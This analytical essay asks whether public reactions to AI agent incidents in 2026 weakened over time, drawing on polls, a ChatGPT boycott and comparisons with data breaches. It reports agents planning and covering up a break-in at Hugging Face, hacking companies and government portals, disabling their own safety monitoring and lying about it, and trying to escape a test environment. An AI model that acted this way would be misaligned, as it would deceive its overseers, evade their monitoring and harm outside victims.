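The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in late July, looked at first like the work of a few agents. OpenAI asked independent researchers to investigate, and they published a 91-page report in late August. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that they found about 1,200 agents had planned the attack together and then tried to cover it up. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" and doubted that the world would get such a clear warning shot again.

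By then other companies had found similar cases. Anthropic reported that its agents had hacked four outside companies, and Meta reported one. OpenAI acknowledged in early September that its agents had also hacked a German wiki, and on September 11 it confirmed that they had targeted RubyGems, which distributes code used across the software industry. Researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages there, while OpenAI called their actions "benign".

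OpenAI then began publishing cases on its own page. The first six reports appeared there in mid-September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). On September 18, Google disclosed that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May (Millar, 2026, *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*).

A case in Australia became public a few days later. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not learn of it until September.

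By October 16, OpenAI's page listed 19 cases. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the four newest all dated from June. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it did not have permission to use.

On October 20 OpenAI described two newer cases in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

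| Became public in 2026 | Company | What its agents had done |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face during a test |
| July to early September | Anthropic, Meta | Hacked four companies (Anthropic) and one company (Meta) |
| Early September | OpenAI | Hacked a German wiki |
| September 11 | OpenAI | Targeted RubyGems |
| Mid-September | OpenAI | Six further cases |
| September 18 | Google | Hacked three companies in May |
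| Late September | OpenAI | Broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June |
| Mid-October | OpenAI | Four further cases from June, for a total of 19 |
| October 20 | OpenAI | Weakened safety monitoring in two cases |

The order of disclosure is quite different from the order of events. Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, before anyone outside had heard about the Hugging Face incident. Someone who read a new story every week or two could easily have thought that OpenAI was repeatedly losing control of its agents despite the outcry, when most of the stories were about the same two months. The October 20 cases were an exception, since one took place on October 3 and OpenAI discovered the other on October 6, well after it had said it was tightening its controls.

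### What "tens of thousands of incidents" counted

On September 26 the news site Axios reported a much larger number of incidents. Unnamed sources quoted in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The same day, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus treated this as a rise in the "toll" in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026).

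Few of these incidents resembled the Hugging Face case. The total includes failed attempts, and most incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Some came from tests in which staff tried to make a model misbehave. Mills gives no count of those that caused or nearly caused harm.

Companies also run so many tests that a low rate of misbehavior produces a large number of incidents. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from a closed test environment in 1.5 percent of runs, in experiments where it could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, a company that ran a million such tests would record 15,000 attempts. If it ran two million, it would record 30,000, even though the model behaved no worse.

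This makes it easy to find fatigue where there is none. One incident in July led to letters from a congressional subcommittee and fifteen state attorneys general, and nobody would expect ten thousand times as many letters in September. The average reaction per incident must have fallen sharply, but mostly because the later count included thousands of failed attempts in laboratories.

### Did reactions shrink from one disclosure to the next?

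The most direct test of habituation would be to count news stories or online searches after each disclosure, adjusting for how serious each case was, but nobody seems to have published such a count. The reactions of companies and officials are easier to date, and they were stronger in September than in July.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. The resignation led to renewed demands for regulation in Washington. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. By September 26, OpenAI had paused training its most capable models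 until it had better safeguards.

If people were simply habituating, the order would have been the opposite, with alarm greatest in July and lower after each new case. But this sequence isn't good evidence of sensitization either. The August report showed that the first incident was far worse than people had believed, so the news had become more alarming. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay were not AI incidents, although Mills writes that the Hugging Face case and those after it led executives to call for a slowdown. An insider who resigns in protest may also persuade people whom a technical report would not.

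The response to the October disclosures is harder to judge. If it was weaker, habituation would be only one of several possible reasons. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman announced on October 6 that more cases were coming and that none was as severe as those already public. A reader who believed this had good reason to pay less attention to a download from June than to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had also said that it no longer let models reach the live internet during training and testing. It also published the cases in batches, so four incidents made one news story.

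#### Officials

The Australian government showed no sign of fatigue. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister considered the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government was planning tougher rules. Australians had been reading about runaway AI agents for months, but the Medicare breach was the first prominent case involving their own government's systems.

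In the United States, Marcus complained on September 26 that the Trump administration had not opened an investigation or even issued a statement. President Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposed slowing its development because he feared that would give China an advantage. After meeting technology executives in September, Trump said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). None of this is evidence of fatigue, because the president objected to regulation itself and there had been no stronger response to earlier incidents.

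#### Commentators

Commentators disagreed about whether the public was alarmed. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026) described worries that had "reached a boil" in offices and around dinner tables by September 12. Two days later, in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), the technology writer Karl Bode complained that the press's "obsession" with AI doom distracted people from the weakness of US regulators.

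Millar argued the opposite on September 22, opening with song lyrics about trying to wake someone up. SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) made the same case in more detail in October. It imagines someone who reads that a senior researcher puts the chance of AI killing everyone at more than one in ten, mentions it to whoever is in the room, and within the hour asks a chatbot to draft an email.

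This picture is plausible, but the post supports it with a survey that YouGov carried out for Yahoo News in October 2025, nine months before the Hugging Face disclosure, so we can't tell from it how people reacted to the incidents. Of the 1,770 American adults surveyed, 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Among those who had used chatbots, 85 percent found them at least somewhat helpful. Because the second figure covers only chatbot users, we can't tell from these figures how many frightened people use chatbots.

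Hindustan Times and SmarterArticles may both be right, because one is about people's feelings and the other is about their behavior. The September and October polls are almost entirely about feelings.

### What pollsters asked

Five polls came out between September 18 and October 21. CBS News's *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development but not stop it. Reuters reported its poll in *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), and Labow (2026) reported the poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The other two were Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the survey for ABC News, the *Washington Post* and the polling company Ipsos.

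| Source | When | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | September 17 to 20 | 1,277 US adults, online | 39% say AI is having a negative impact on society, 11% a positive one |
| Labow | September 24 to 28 | 2,140 US adults, online and by telephone | 64% think AI is developing too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 30 | US adults | 73% are very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival |
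| ABC News | Published October 21 | US adults | 57% say AI is bad for society, 33% see a high risk of human extinction from its growth |

The September and October polls used different thresholds, so the drop from 73 to 33 percent in the share who feared for human survival is not evidence of a trend. In September, Quinnipiac counted anyone who was at least "somewhat concerned" about a potential threat, while the October pollsters counted only people who saw a "high risk". Quinnipiac's "very concerned" group was 38 percent, which is close to the October figure. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent might well be somewhat concerned without calling the risk high.

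The results on society are misleading in the other direction. In the Reuters poll in September, 39 percent took a negative view of AI's impact, and half were unsure or gave no answer. In the October poll, 57 percent called AI bad for society, but 99 percent took a side. Many of those who were undecided in September would presumably have called AI bad if they had felt they had to choose.

Even polls on the same policy, taken within two weeks of each other, produced quite different results. In a Reuters poll, 55 percent said slowing AI development would be a good thing. Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do. Forty-seven percent chose slowing down, and another 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, so 77 percent favored at least a slowdown.

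These polls also don't isolate the reaction to agent incidents. When Quinnipiac asked what worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous agents. Jobs were a large part of the worry too. A truck driver in rural Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, which doesn't depend on any agent incident.

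In the October poll, the question closest to the incidents was about AI hacking secure computer systems. Seventy-three percent saw a high risk of this, more than for job losses (65 percent) or people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62 percent). Americans may have had the news about OpenAI's agents in mind, or they may have been thinking of criminals using AI. Without earlier results for the same question, it's impossible to tell how much the incidents contributed.

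### Questions asked more than once

Two of the pollsters repeated a question from earlier in the year. Reuters has asked about AI's impact on society since March, and the share of respondents who called it negative rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest so far.

This rise of 3 points is small enough to be due to chance. The September poll has a margin of error of 3 percentage points, and if the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. The record high is also weak evidence that opinion changed. If Reuters had asked the question every month from March to September, the last of the seven results would have been the highest about one time in seven even if opinion had stayed the same.

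Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53 percent expected more harm, a share the pollsters describe as little changed. The Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and most of OpenAI's disclosures all happened between the two polls.

These results count against the idea that Americans were becoming more relaxed about AI as incidents accumulated. They also show much less new alarm than September's headlines suggest. Most people who thought AI harmful in September probably already thought so in March, for reasons such as jobs. Anyone who had already chosen the most negative answer couldn't choose a more negative one after an agent hacked a company.

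Attention to the news seems to have been high. Sixty-nine percent of people told Reuters they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. By comparison, 16 percent of the people whose browsing histories Bhagavatula and colleagues examined had opened a page about any of six major security incidents. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because people overstate how closely they follow the news, and hearing a story on television would count as following it. The Reuters question was also about the companies' response, not the incidents.

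A better series of polls would ask people about each incident soon after it was disclosed, using the same wording each time, and would include a question about how serious they thought it was. Quinnipiac and Reuters could still detect fatigue later if they keep repeating their questions. Neither published a repeat between the October disclosures and the end of that month.

### Why worried people can still be fatigued

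High worry in a poll doesn't rule out fatigue. People still tell pollsters they worry about data breaches, even though most customers of breached companies stay. In Vance and colleagues' app experiment, a poll only of how concerned the students were about risky permissions would not have shown that the warnings had lost their effect.

Polls on AI suggest a similar gap between opinion and behavior. In the October survey, 57 percent called AI bad for society, but 50 percent said it was good for them personally. Americans under 30 were the most negative, with 65 percent calling it bad for society. Yet earlier AP-NORC research had found that young adults were ahead of other age groups in adopting AI. The young people who dislike AI may not be the ones who use it most, but at least some must both dislike it and use it.

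People can use AI and worry about it without contradiction, because giving up a chatbot would deprive them of a useful tool and have almost no effect on whether a company trains a dangerous system. Like the resigned consumers in Turow and colleagues' survey, people who keep using AI may still want strict rules. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it.

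This support may put little pressure on politicians. Labow reports that 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23 percent preferred the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans. A voter who wants strict rules but sees no difference between the parties on AI has little reason to change their vote over it. So if politicians fail to act, that doesn't necessarily mean voters have got used to incidents.

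The relevant measure of fatigue is how many people act after each new incident, for example by writing to a representative, canceling a subscription or no longer giving an agent access to their files. Those numbers could all fall steadily even if a poll stayed at 73 percent for five years.

### The ChatGPT boycott of February 2026

Earlier in the year, chatbot users had shown that they could react by leaving. In late February, OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon, which had just fallen out with Anthropic over the limits Anthropic wanted on military use. Critics urged people to delete ChatGPT. US uninstalls of its mobile app rose 295 percent in a day, according to the app-data firm Sensor Tower, and Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

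The 295 percent figure is the increase in deletions of the app from one day to the next, which means deletions roughly quadrupled. It does not measure the share of users who left, which also depends on how many people have the app and how many delete it on an ordinary day.

Suppose an app has 100 million American users, and 100,000 of them delete it on a normal day. A rise of 295 percent brings this to 395,000, so the boycott accounts for 295,000 deletions, or about 0.3 percent of users. If only 20,000 normally delete it each day, the same percentage rise adds 59,000 deletions, or about 0.06 percent of users.

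How much the company loses also depends on how long the surge lasts:

| What happens after the first day (invented figures) | Extra deletions in total | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions return to normal at once | 295,000 | 0.3% |
| The excess halves every day | About 590,000 | 0.6% |
| The excess stays the same for 30 days | 8.85 million | 8.9% |

The 295 percent figure is consistent with all three rows because it covers only one day. Even a full month of deletion figures wouldn't show how many customers OpenAI lost for good. People can delete the app and keep using the website, or reinstall the app the following week. Some may have had it for months without opening it. Paying customers matter most to the company's income, and deleting the app doesn't automatically cancel a subscription.

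A top App Store ranking has similar limits as evidence. The ranking depends mainly on recent downloads, so an app that few people have can overtake one that most interested people installed years ago. Claude's rise suggests that many people wanted a replacement and did not give up on chatbots. But we can't tell from it how many of Claude's new users had left ChatGPT, since the publicity about Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon would have attracted other people too.

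Measuring any lasting loss would require comparing ChatGPT's weekly active users and subscription income from January 2026 onward with their growth before the deal, as with Medibank and Coupang.

The boycott was also a reaction to the decision by OpenAI's leaders to sign the agreement, not to misbehavior by an AI system. Customers who objected could hold those leaders responsible and switch to a company that had just taken the opposite position, even though doing so hurt it somewhat. When agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all turned out to have hacked other companies, customers could not draw such a contrast between them. Someone who had switched to Claude on principle in February would have learned that summer that Anthropic's agents had broken into four companies.

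The boycott shows that at least some people will leave a chatbot over a principle, and that they can do so within a day. It can't be treated as the first in a series of incidents that each drove away fewer users, because the later events were of a different kind.

### Usage and share prices after the agent incidents

Uninstalls in February could be compared with those after the Hugging Face disclosure in July or the report of September 26, but figures for the later dates do not seem to be public. A small rise would be hard to interpret anyway. Ordinary users lost nothing when agents broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI's agents also leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users, according to Mills. If users reacted mainly to their own losses, the image leak should have led more of them to leave than the much larger attack.

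The Home Depot study compared stores with and without a competitor nearby, a method that would be hard to apply here. Almost anyone who can use ChatGPT can also use Claude or Gemini, so no group of customers lacks an alternative. Comparing ChatGPT's users with Claude's or Gemini's doesn't work well either, because their makers disclosed their own incidents within weeks of each other. Comparing paying and non-paying users might be more informative, as might studying business customers who let agents into their own systems.

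Share prices are also hard to interpret. Google and Meta are the easiest of these companies to study because their shares have traded for many years, but they make most of their money from advertising, so a few hacked companies would barely affect what investors expect them to earn. Google also disclosed the three May break-ins less than a week after the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Investors were already reconsidering how fast the whole industry would grow, which could have moved Google's share price far more than the break-ins.

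The September 26 report appeared on a Saturday, so an event study would have to start with Monday's trading. By then investors had also learned that OpenAI was pausing the training of its most capable models. A fall in the shares of companies that sell it chips or computing power could have been a reaction to the incidents or to the prospect of fewer orders, and there is no way to tell which from a single day's price. No event study of the 2026 disclosures appears to have been published yet, and with fewer than a dozen announcement dates, several only days apart, even a careful one could detect only a large reaction.

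## Which explanations carry over to AI

Without figures on lost users or share prices, we can't check directly whether reactions to AI incidents are weakening. But each explanation for weak reactions to data breaches depends on certain conditions, and we can ask whether AI incidents meet them.

### The cases side by side

The agent incidents of 2026 mostly hurt companies and government agencies. In an earlier case, an AI system harmed individuals who may never have used it. In late December 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, let users make sexualized images of real women and minors. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. xAI then restricted image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked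 edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

| Case | Who was harmed | How visible the harm was | Could victims leave? | What customers or victims did | Investors and press | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Depot, 2014 | Shoppers and their banks | Visible on card statements | Yes, easily | Kept visiting | A journalist broke the news | No new national law |
| US personnel agency, 2015 | Federal staff, applicants and their relatives | Mostly invisible | No | Tweeted in bursts | No shares to sell; weeks of news | The director resigned |
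| Equifax, 2017 | About 147 million people | Invisible until a thief used the data | No | Few froze their credit | Shares fell 35%; record searches | Large settlement; free credit freezes |
| Medibank, 2022 | Current and former customers | Very visible once health records were online | Yes, but without getting their data back | Mostly stayed | Shares fell 18% in a day | Much higher penalties |
| SK Telecom, 2025 | 23 million users | Mostly invisible, but the danger was easy to grasp | Yes, at first often for a fee | 3.5% went to the main rivals | Press followed daily departures | Record fine; end of exit fees |
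| KT, 2025 | 16,647 people | Visible as charges on some phone bills | Yes, free for two weeks | 1.7% went to the main rivals in those weeks | Press followed daily departures | Fine; police referral |
| Coupang, 2025 | Holders of 33.7 million accounts | Mostly invisible | Yes, but few services were comparable | Used it less, then mostly came back | Press followed daily users | Larger record fine |
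| Grok images, from December 2025 | Women and minors in the images | Very visible | No | No figures | Public uproar | Two countries blocked it |
| AI agents, 2026 | Companies and agencies | Some victims learned months later | No | No figures | Heavy coverage; no event study | Letters in the US; Australia planned tougher rules |

Customers reacted most strongly in South Korea, where leaving either removed a danger or got them a cheap phone. Governments, by contrast, acted over Equifax and Grok, whose victims could not leave, and over Medibank, whose customers mostly stayed.

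The agent incidents look most like the Equifax breach, because in both the victims were not customers of the company responsible. But nearly all the cases in the table were unusually large or alarming, so it can't show how people react to an ordinary incident.

### Resignation and perceived inevitability

Resignation can weaken people's reaction to a breach when they want control over their data but think they can't get it. Many Americans feel something similar about AI. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports that 57 percent of people surveyed in June 2025 said they had little or no control over whether AI was part of their lives, while 13 percent said they had a great deal or quite a bit. Sixty-one percent wanted more control, up 6 points from 2024.

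Turow and colleagues define a resigned person as someone who wants control and believes they lack it. Between 18 percent (57 + 61 − 100) and 57 percent of Pew's respondents fit that definition. Even the upper limit is below the 74 percent who were resigned about their data in 2022, so resignation about AI appears to be less common, although the two surveys worded their questions differently.

People can also feel that AI is unavoidable and be happy about it. For *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), Edelman surveyed about 1,000 people in each of five countries. Among those who distrusted AI, 67 percent in the United States and 71 percent in Britain felt that generative AI was "being forced upon me whether I want it or not". But 48 percent of Americans who trusted AI felt the same, as did 85 percent of Chinese respondents who trusted it. China also had the largest share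 of people who embraced the growing use of AI (54 percent, compared with 17 percent in the United States). So a high figure on this kind of question doesn't by itself indicate resignation, and neither does the 46 percent of Americans who told Talker Research (2026) that AI is everywhere and nearly impossible to escape.

Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2026), in *When the Future Feels Foreclosed*, describe an "AI resignation" that goes beyond privacy. They build on Draper and Turow's work and on workshops with German pupils aged 15 to 18. The pupils felt they had little power over a future that AI seemed to have already determined. They set limits on their screen time, switched them off and blamed themselves. One said, "I think we're all just getting dumber." The workshops don't show how common this feeling is, and the pupils were talking about schoolwork and social media, which are part of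 their daily lives, unlike AI break-ins.

Frimpong and Hogan (2026), in *AI Fatalism's Impact on Perceived Job Outcomes*, propose an experiment that could show whether AI makes people give up. Participants compare themselves with AI-generated work. Frimpong and Hogan treat fatalism about AI as a form of learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they wrongly believe effort is useless. They were still collecting data when they published the design.

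#### Expecting AI without accepting it

People who expect advanced AI may still want to influence how it is developed. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Seventy-five percent expected someone to develop AI that performs as well as human experts, and 67 percent expected AI far beyond human ability. Yet nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove the AI safe.

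Perceived inevitability and support for regulation even seem to go together. Among people who knew the most about AI's current abilities, 86 percent expected expert-level AI, compared with 59 percent of those who knew the least. The better-informed group was also more likely to want strong rules. The survey's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and respondents read about the technology's benefits and "extreme risks" before answering. This may have increased support for regulation, but it doesn't easily explain why the most knowledgeable people favored it most.

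A survey about personal data found a similar, weaker result. According to SC Media's *Internet users increasingly frustrated by AI slop and data leaks* (2026), more than half of the internet users surveyed by Incogni, which sells data-removal services, thought exposure of their data was inevitable. But 58 percent had deleted a social media or messaging account because of stress, anxiety or privacy concerns. So at least 8 percent must have deleted an account despite thinking exposure inevitable, and the true overlap could be much larger.

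Resignation would be more serious if it extended to politics. Resigned consumers in Turow and colleagues' survey could still hope for help from Congress. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that in May, two-thirds of Americans thought government policy certainly or probably would not ensure appropriate use of AI. But people can doubt that politicians will act without thinking that nothing politicians could do would work. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans still wanted strict regulation.

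If resignation carries over to AI, people will keep using chatbots after an incident while telling pollsters they want strict rules. They should become more active when someone offers them a step that seems likely to work. Without such a step, even a severe incident could leave them worried and passive.

### Missing alternatives

This explanation applies to some people affected by AI incidents and not to others.

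#### Consumers

Individual chatbot users can switch easily. The Next Web (2026) reports that 49 percent of the 5,119 adults surveyed for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) used AI chatbots. The shares who had used each of seven leading chatbots, from ChatGPT (44 percent) to Character.ai (3 percent), add up to 116 percent, so the average user had tried more than two. Someone who already has Gemini on their phone can stop opening ChatGPT without learning anything new, though they may miss their old conversations.

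If such people stay after an incident, a lack of competitors can't be the reason. They may also protect themselves without leaving. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) describes interviews with 21 people who used general chatbots for mental health support. Ten withheld or disguised personal details. Of the other eleven, seven recognized that their data might be misused but cared more about immediate relief. The ten who took precautions would seem indifferent if concern were measured by counting lost customers, as would the shoppers who switched from debit to credit cards.

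#### Businesses

Companies that rely on AI agents may find it much harder to switch developers. A business that has built its billing or customer service around one developer's agents has to test any replacement, connect it to its own systems and retrain its staff. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) cites research by the consulting firm Deloitte in which nearly two-thirds of businesses were likely to redesign or deeply transform key processes around AI. In the author's own research, 86 percent of business owners and executives agreed that full ownership and control of their AI systems should be a priority.

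Neither figure measures how hard it is to switch. A company can redesign its processes so that it can replace one developer with another, and executives who value control have a reason to do so. But a business that depends on one developer will probably respond to an incident by restricting what the agents may do, and reconsider the developer when the contract ends. A study of cancellations in the month after an incident would miss both reactions.

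#### Third parties

Some victims of AI incidents, like Equifax's victims, have no customer relationship to end. Canceling a ChatGPT subscription would not have protected Hugging Face, and a woman whose picture someone altered with Grok may never have had an account. Victims sometimes can't tell whose system harmed them. According to Booth, the developer was unknown in more than a third of the incidents since 2023 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports.

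Third parties can still sue, complain to a regulator or speak to journalists, and some are better placed to do so than the victims of a typical breach. Equifax's settlement came to less than $3 for each victim, too little for most people to pursue alone, but a company that has lost control of its servers has lawyers and a large loss to recover. These victims' response to agent incidents may therefore be more visible in courts than in markets.

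#### When every developer has incidents

Switching protects a customer only if the new developer is safer than the old one. Suppose an agent has a 5 percent chance each year of causing a business a loss of $1 million, an average loss of $50,000 a year. The benefit of switching depends on the rival:

| Rival's annual chance of the same loss | Average annual saving from switching |
|---|---|
| 5% | $0 |
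| 4% | $10,000 |
| 1% | $40,000 |

If switching costs $100,000, the business would recover that cost in ten years with the second rival and in two and a half years with the third. It would never recover the cost with the first, however angry it was.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed break-ins, but customers could not reliably compare the rates because the companies ran different numbers of tests and chose what to publish. A customer who concludes that the developers are all equally risky will stay with their current one or choose on price, as some of KT's customers may have done.

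Ordinary users also gain little personal safety by leaving a developer after its agent attacks someone else. The ChatGPT boycott suggests that some will leave on principle, but they need a competitor that seems to behave better. Independent figures on each developer's incidents would help them choose one.

### Learning that harm is small

It was reasonable for many breach victims to react less. A thief with a card number can usually take only a limited amount, the bank refunds most of it, and a new card ends the danger. Thieves also use each batch of card numbers in much the same way, so a shopper who lost nothing after three breaches has some reason to be calm about the fourth. This reasoning works when future incidents resemble past ones and the possible loss is limited.

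It was already less sound for medical histories and Social Security numbers, where the danger doesn't end with a new card.

Whether the reasoning works for AI depends on why an incident happened. Booth distinguishes between harms caused by a system's limitations and harms driven by technical advances. A self-driving car that fails to detect a cyclist belongs to the first group, and better technology should make such accidents rarer. Deepfakes belong to the second, since reports of them grew as the technology became more convincing and easier to use. The agents' break-ins seem to belong there too, because a weak agent would have failed to get into Hugging Face, and a much stronger one might get into a bank or a power company and cause losses too large for any bank to refund.

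The incidents of 2026 don't yet show growing severity. Most took place within a few months, and Altman said that the cases still to come in October were less severe than those already public. Developers may improve their safeguards faster than their agents' ability to do damage grows. But if they don't, a long record of minor incidents could be badly misleading.

#### A reassuring record and a growing danger

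Take an invented case in which a minor AI incident costs $1 million and a severe one costs $50 billion. Before any incident, an observer expects an average cost of $20 million, and gives that guess as much weight as ten real incidents. All the incidents then turn out to be minor. After *n* of them, the observer's estimate, in millions of dollars, is:

estimate = (10 × 20 + *n* × 1) / (10 + *n*)

Meanwhile, agents become more capable and more common. Each year brings more incidents, and each incident has a higher chance of being severe:

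| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that year | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Observer's estimate at the end of the year | $10.5 million | $2.6 million | $1.2 million |
| True chance that an incident is severe | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| True expected cost of an incident | $1.5 million | $3.5 million | $11 million |
| Chance of at least one severe incident that year | 0.01% | 0.5% | 18% |

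The observer greatly overestimates the expected cost at first and greatly underestimates it later. By the end of the third year, the estimate has fallen by 94 percent, while the true expected cost has risen sevenfold. The observer's mistake is to treat the incidents of the first year as evidence about the much more capable agents of the third. The observer would probably not discover this mistake from the record, because there is about an 81 percent chance that all three years pass without a severe incident.

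Even if the danger had stayed constant, 1,110 minor incidents would not rule out a large expected loss from the next one. By a common rule of thumb, if something hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its chance is below 3/*n*, which here is about 1 in 370. A 1 in 370 chance of losing $50 billion is an expected loss of $135 million per incident, more than a hundred times the observer's estimate.

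A better-informed observer would look at what the agents tried to do as well as how much harm they did. Hundreds of agents planning an attack together is important evidence about what later systems might do, even if the victim recovers within a week, and is much more informative than a copied table of hospital beds.

#### Have people learned that AI is harmless?

Most people have little direct experience of harm from AI to learn from. In Edelman's survey, only 8 percent of AI users who embraced its growing use, and 18 percent of those who rejected it, had had a "very bad" experience with generative AI. So most users who reject it do so for other reasons, and using AI safely has not persuaded them that it is harmless.

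Telling people that more capable AI is coming may not be enough to concern them if past incidents have been mild. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a study in which Menon and Zhang had American adults read about rapid progress in AI. The readers predicted that automation might come somewhat sooner, but their policy preferences barely changed. The study was about jobs, and people might react differently to forecasts of AI attacks. But if it takes experience to change people's minds, those who have learned that incidents do little harm would respond weakly to minor ones and then suddenly to an expensive one, so an incident would have to do serious damage to serve as a warning.

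### Habituation

Habituation is strongest when a mild stimulus repeats often in a similar form. AI incidents as a group vary much more than security pop-ups. Before 2023, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation programs were among the systems that appeared most often in incident reports. Since then, according to Booth, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those three combined. Incidents in which agents plan an attack together are different from all of these. Being bored with stories about fake videos does not make someone used to stories about hacked companies.

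But new stories about agents could soon sound alike. OpenAI publishes its cases on one page, often several at a time, and many involve an agent entering or downloading something without permission. By the nineteenth report, a reader may notice only that another one has appeared. If habituation carries over to similar stories, readers could pay less attention to a severe case because it appears in the same list as the minor ones. OpenAI could reduce this risk by announcing severe cases separately, much as the researchers slowed habituation by changing how their warnings looked.

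People who review incidents for a living may be the most at risk of habituation. A member of the public hears about a new case every week or two, whereas staff at AI companies may look through many alerts a day, most of them harmless. The reviewers' situation is much closer to that of the students in the app store experiment. Habituated reviewers would be a problem even if the public stayed attentive, because the public depends on them to notice the serious cases.

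#### Signs of boredom

General opinion gives mixed evidence. Talker Research found that 54 percent of Americans were getting tired of hearing about AI, but people can be tired of chatbot advertisements and still be shocked by an AI attack. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, the same share as in 2023. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that the share who say AI makes them feel worried has fallen over three years to around four in ten.

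Stable averages can also hide people moving in opposite directions. In the Rutgers survey, overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at about 46 percent between late 2024 and August 2026, while it fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. These shifts probably have more to do with party politics than with habituation, but they show that some people could be becoming less worried even when a national average is flat.

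#### Which new incidents would get attention

Variety may not be enough to renew attention if the new incidents concern things people find remote. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize them, and messages about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. A hack of a software company involves neither jobs nor children. The Grok images involved minors, and the harm was one that anyone could understand, which may help explain why governments acted so quickly.

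People may respond differently to incidents than to messages, and an actual disaster could make a remote danger feel close. Still, the result suggests that the public may not react most strongly to the failures most relevant to catastrophic risk. If a chatbot harmed a child, the response could be strong, but it would probably lead to rules about chatbots and children rather than rules about autonomous agents.

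### A changing mix of incidents

The composition effect almost certainly applies to AI. According to Booth, reports of AI incidents rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and there were more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, attributes part of the increase to closer media scrutiny. The types of incidents reported also changed. Reports of people misusing AI, especially for scams and disinformation, grew eightfold between 2022 and 2025, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025.

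As companies and journalists search harder for AI incidents, they will find more minor ones, which should lower the average reaction. Official reports may be less affected because, unlike many US breach laws, the AI laws of the European Union and California require developers to report only the most serious incidents. A series of reports with a high, stable threshold would make it easier to compare reactions over time.

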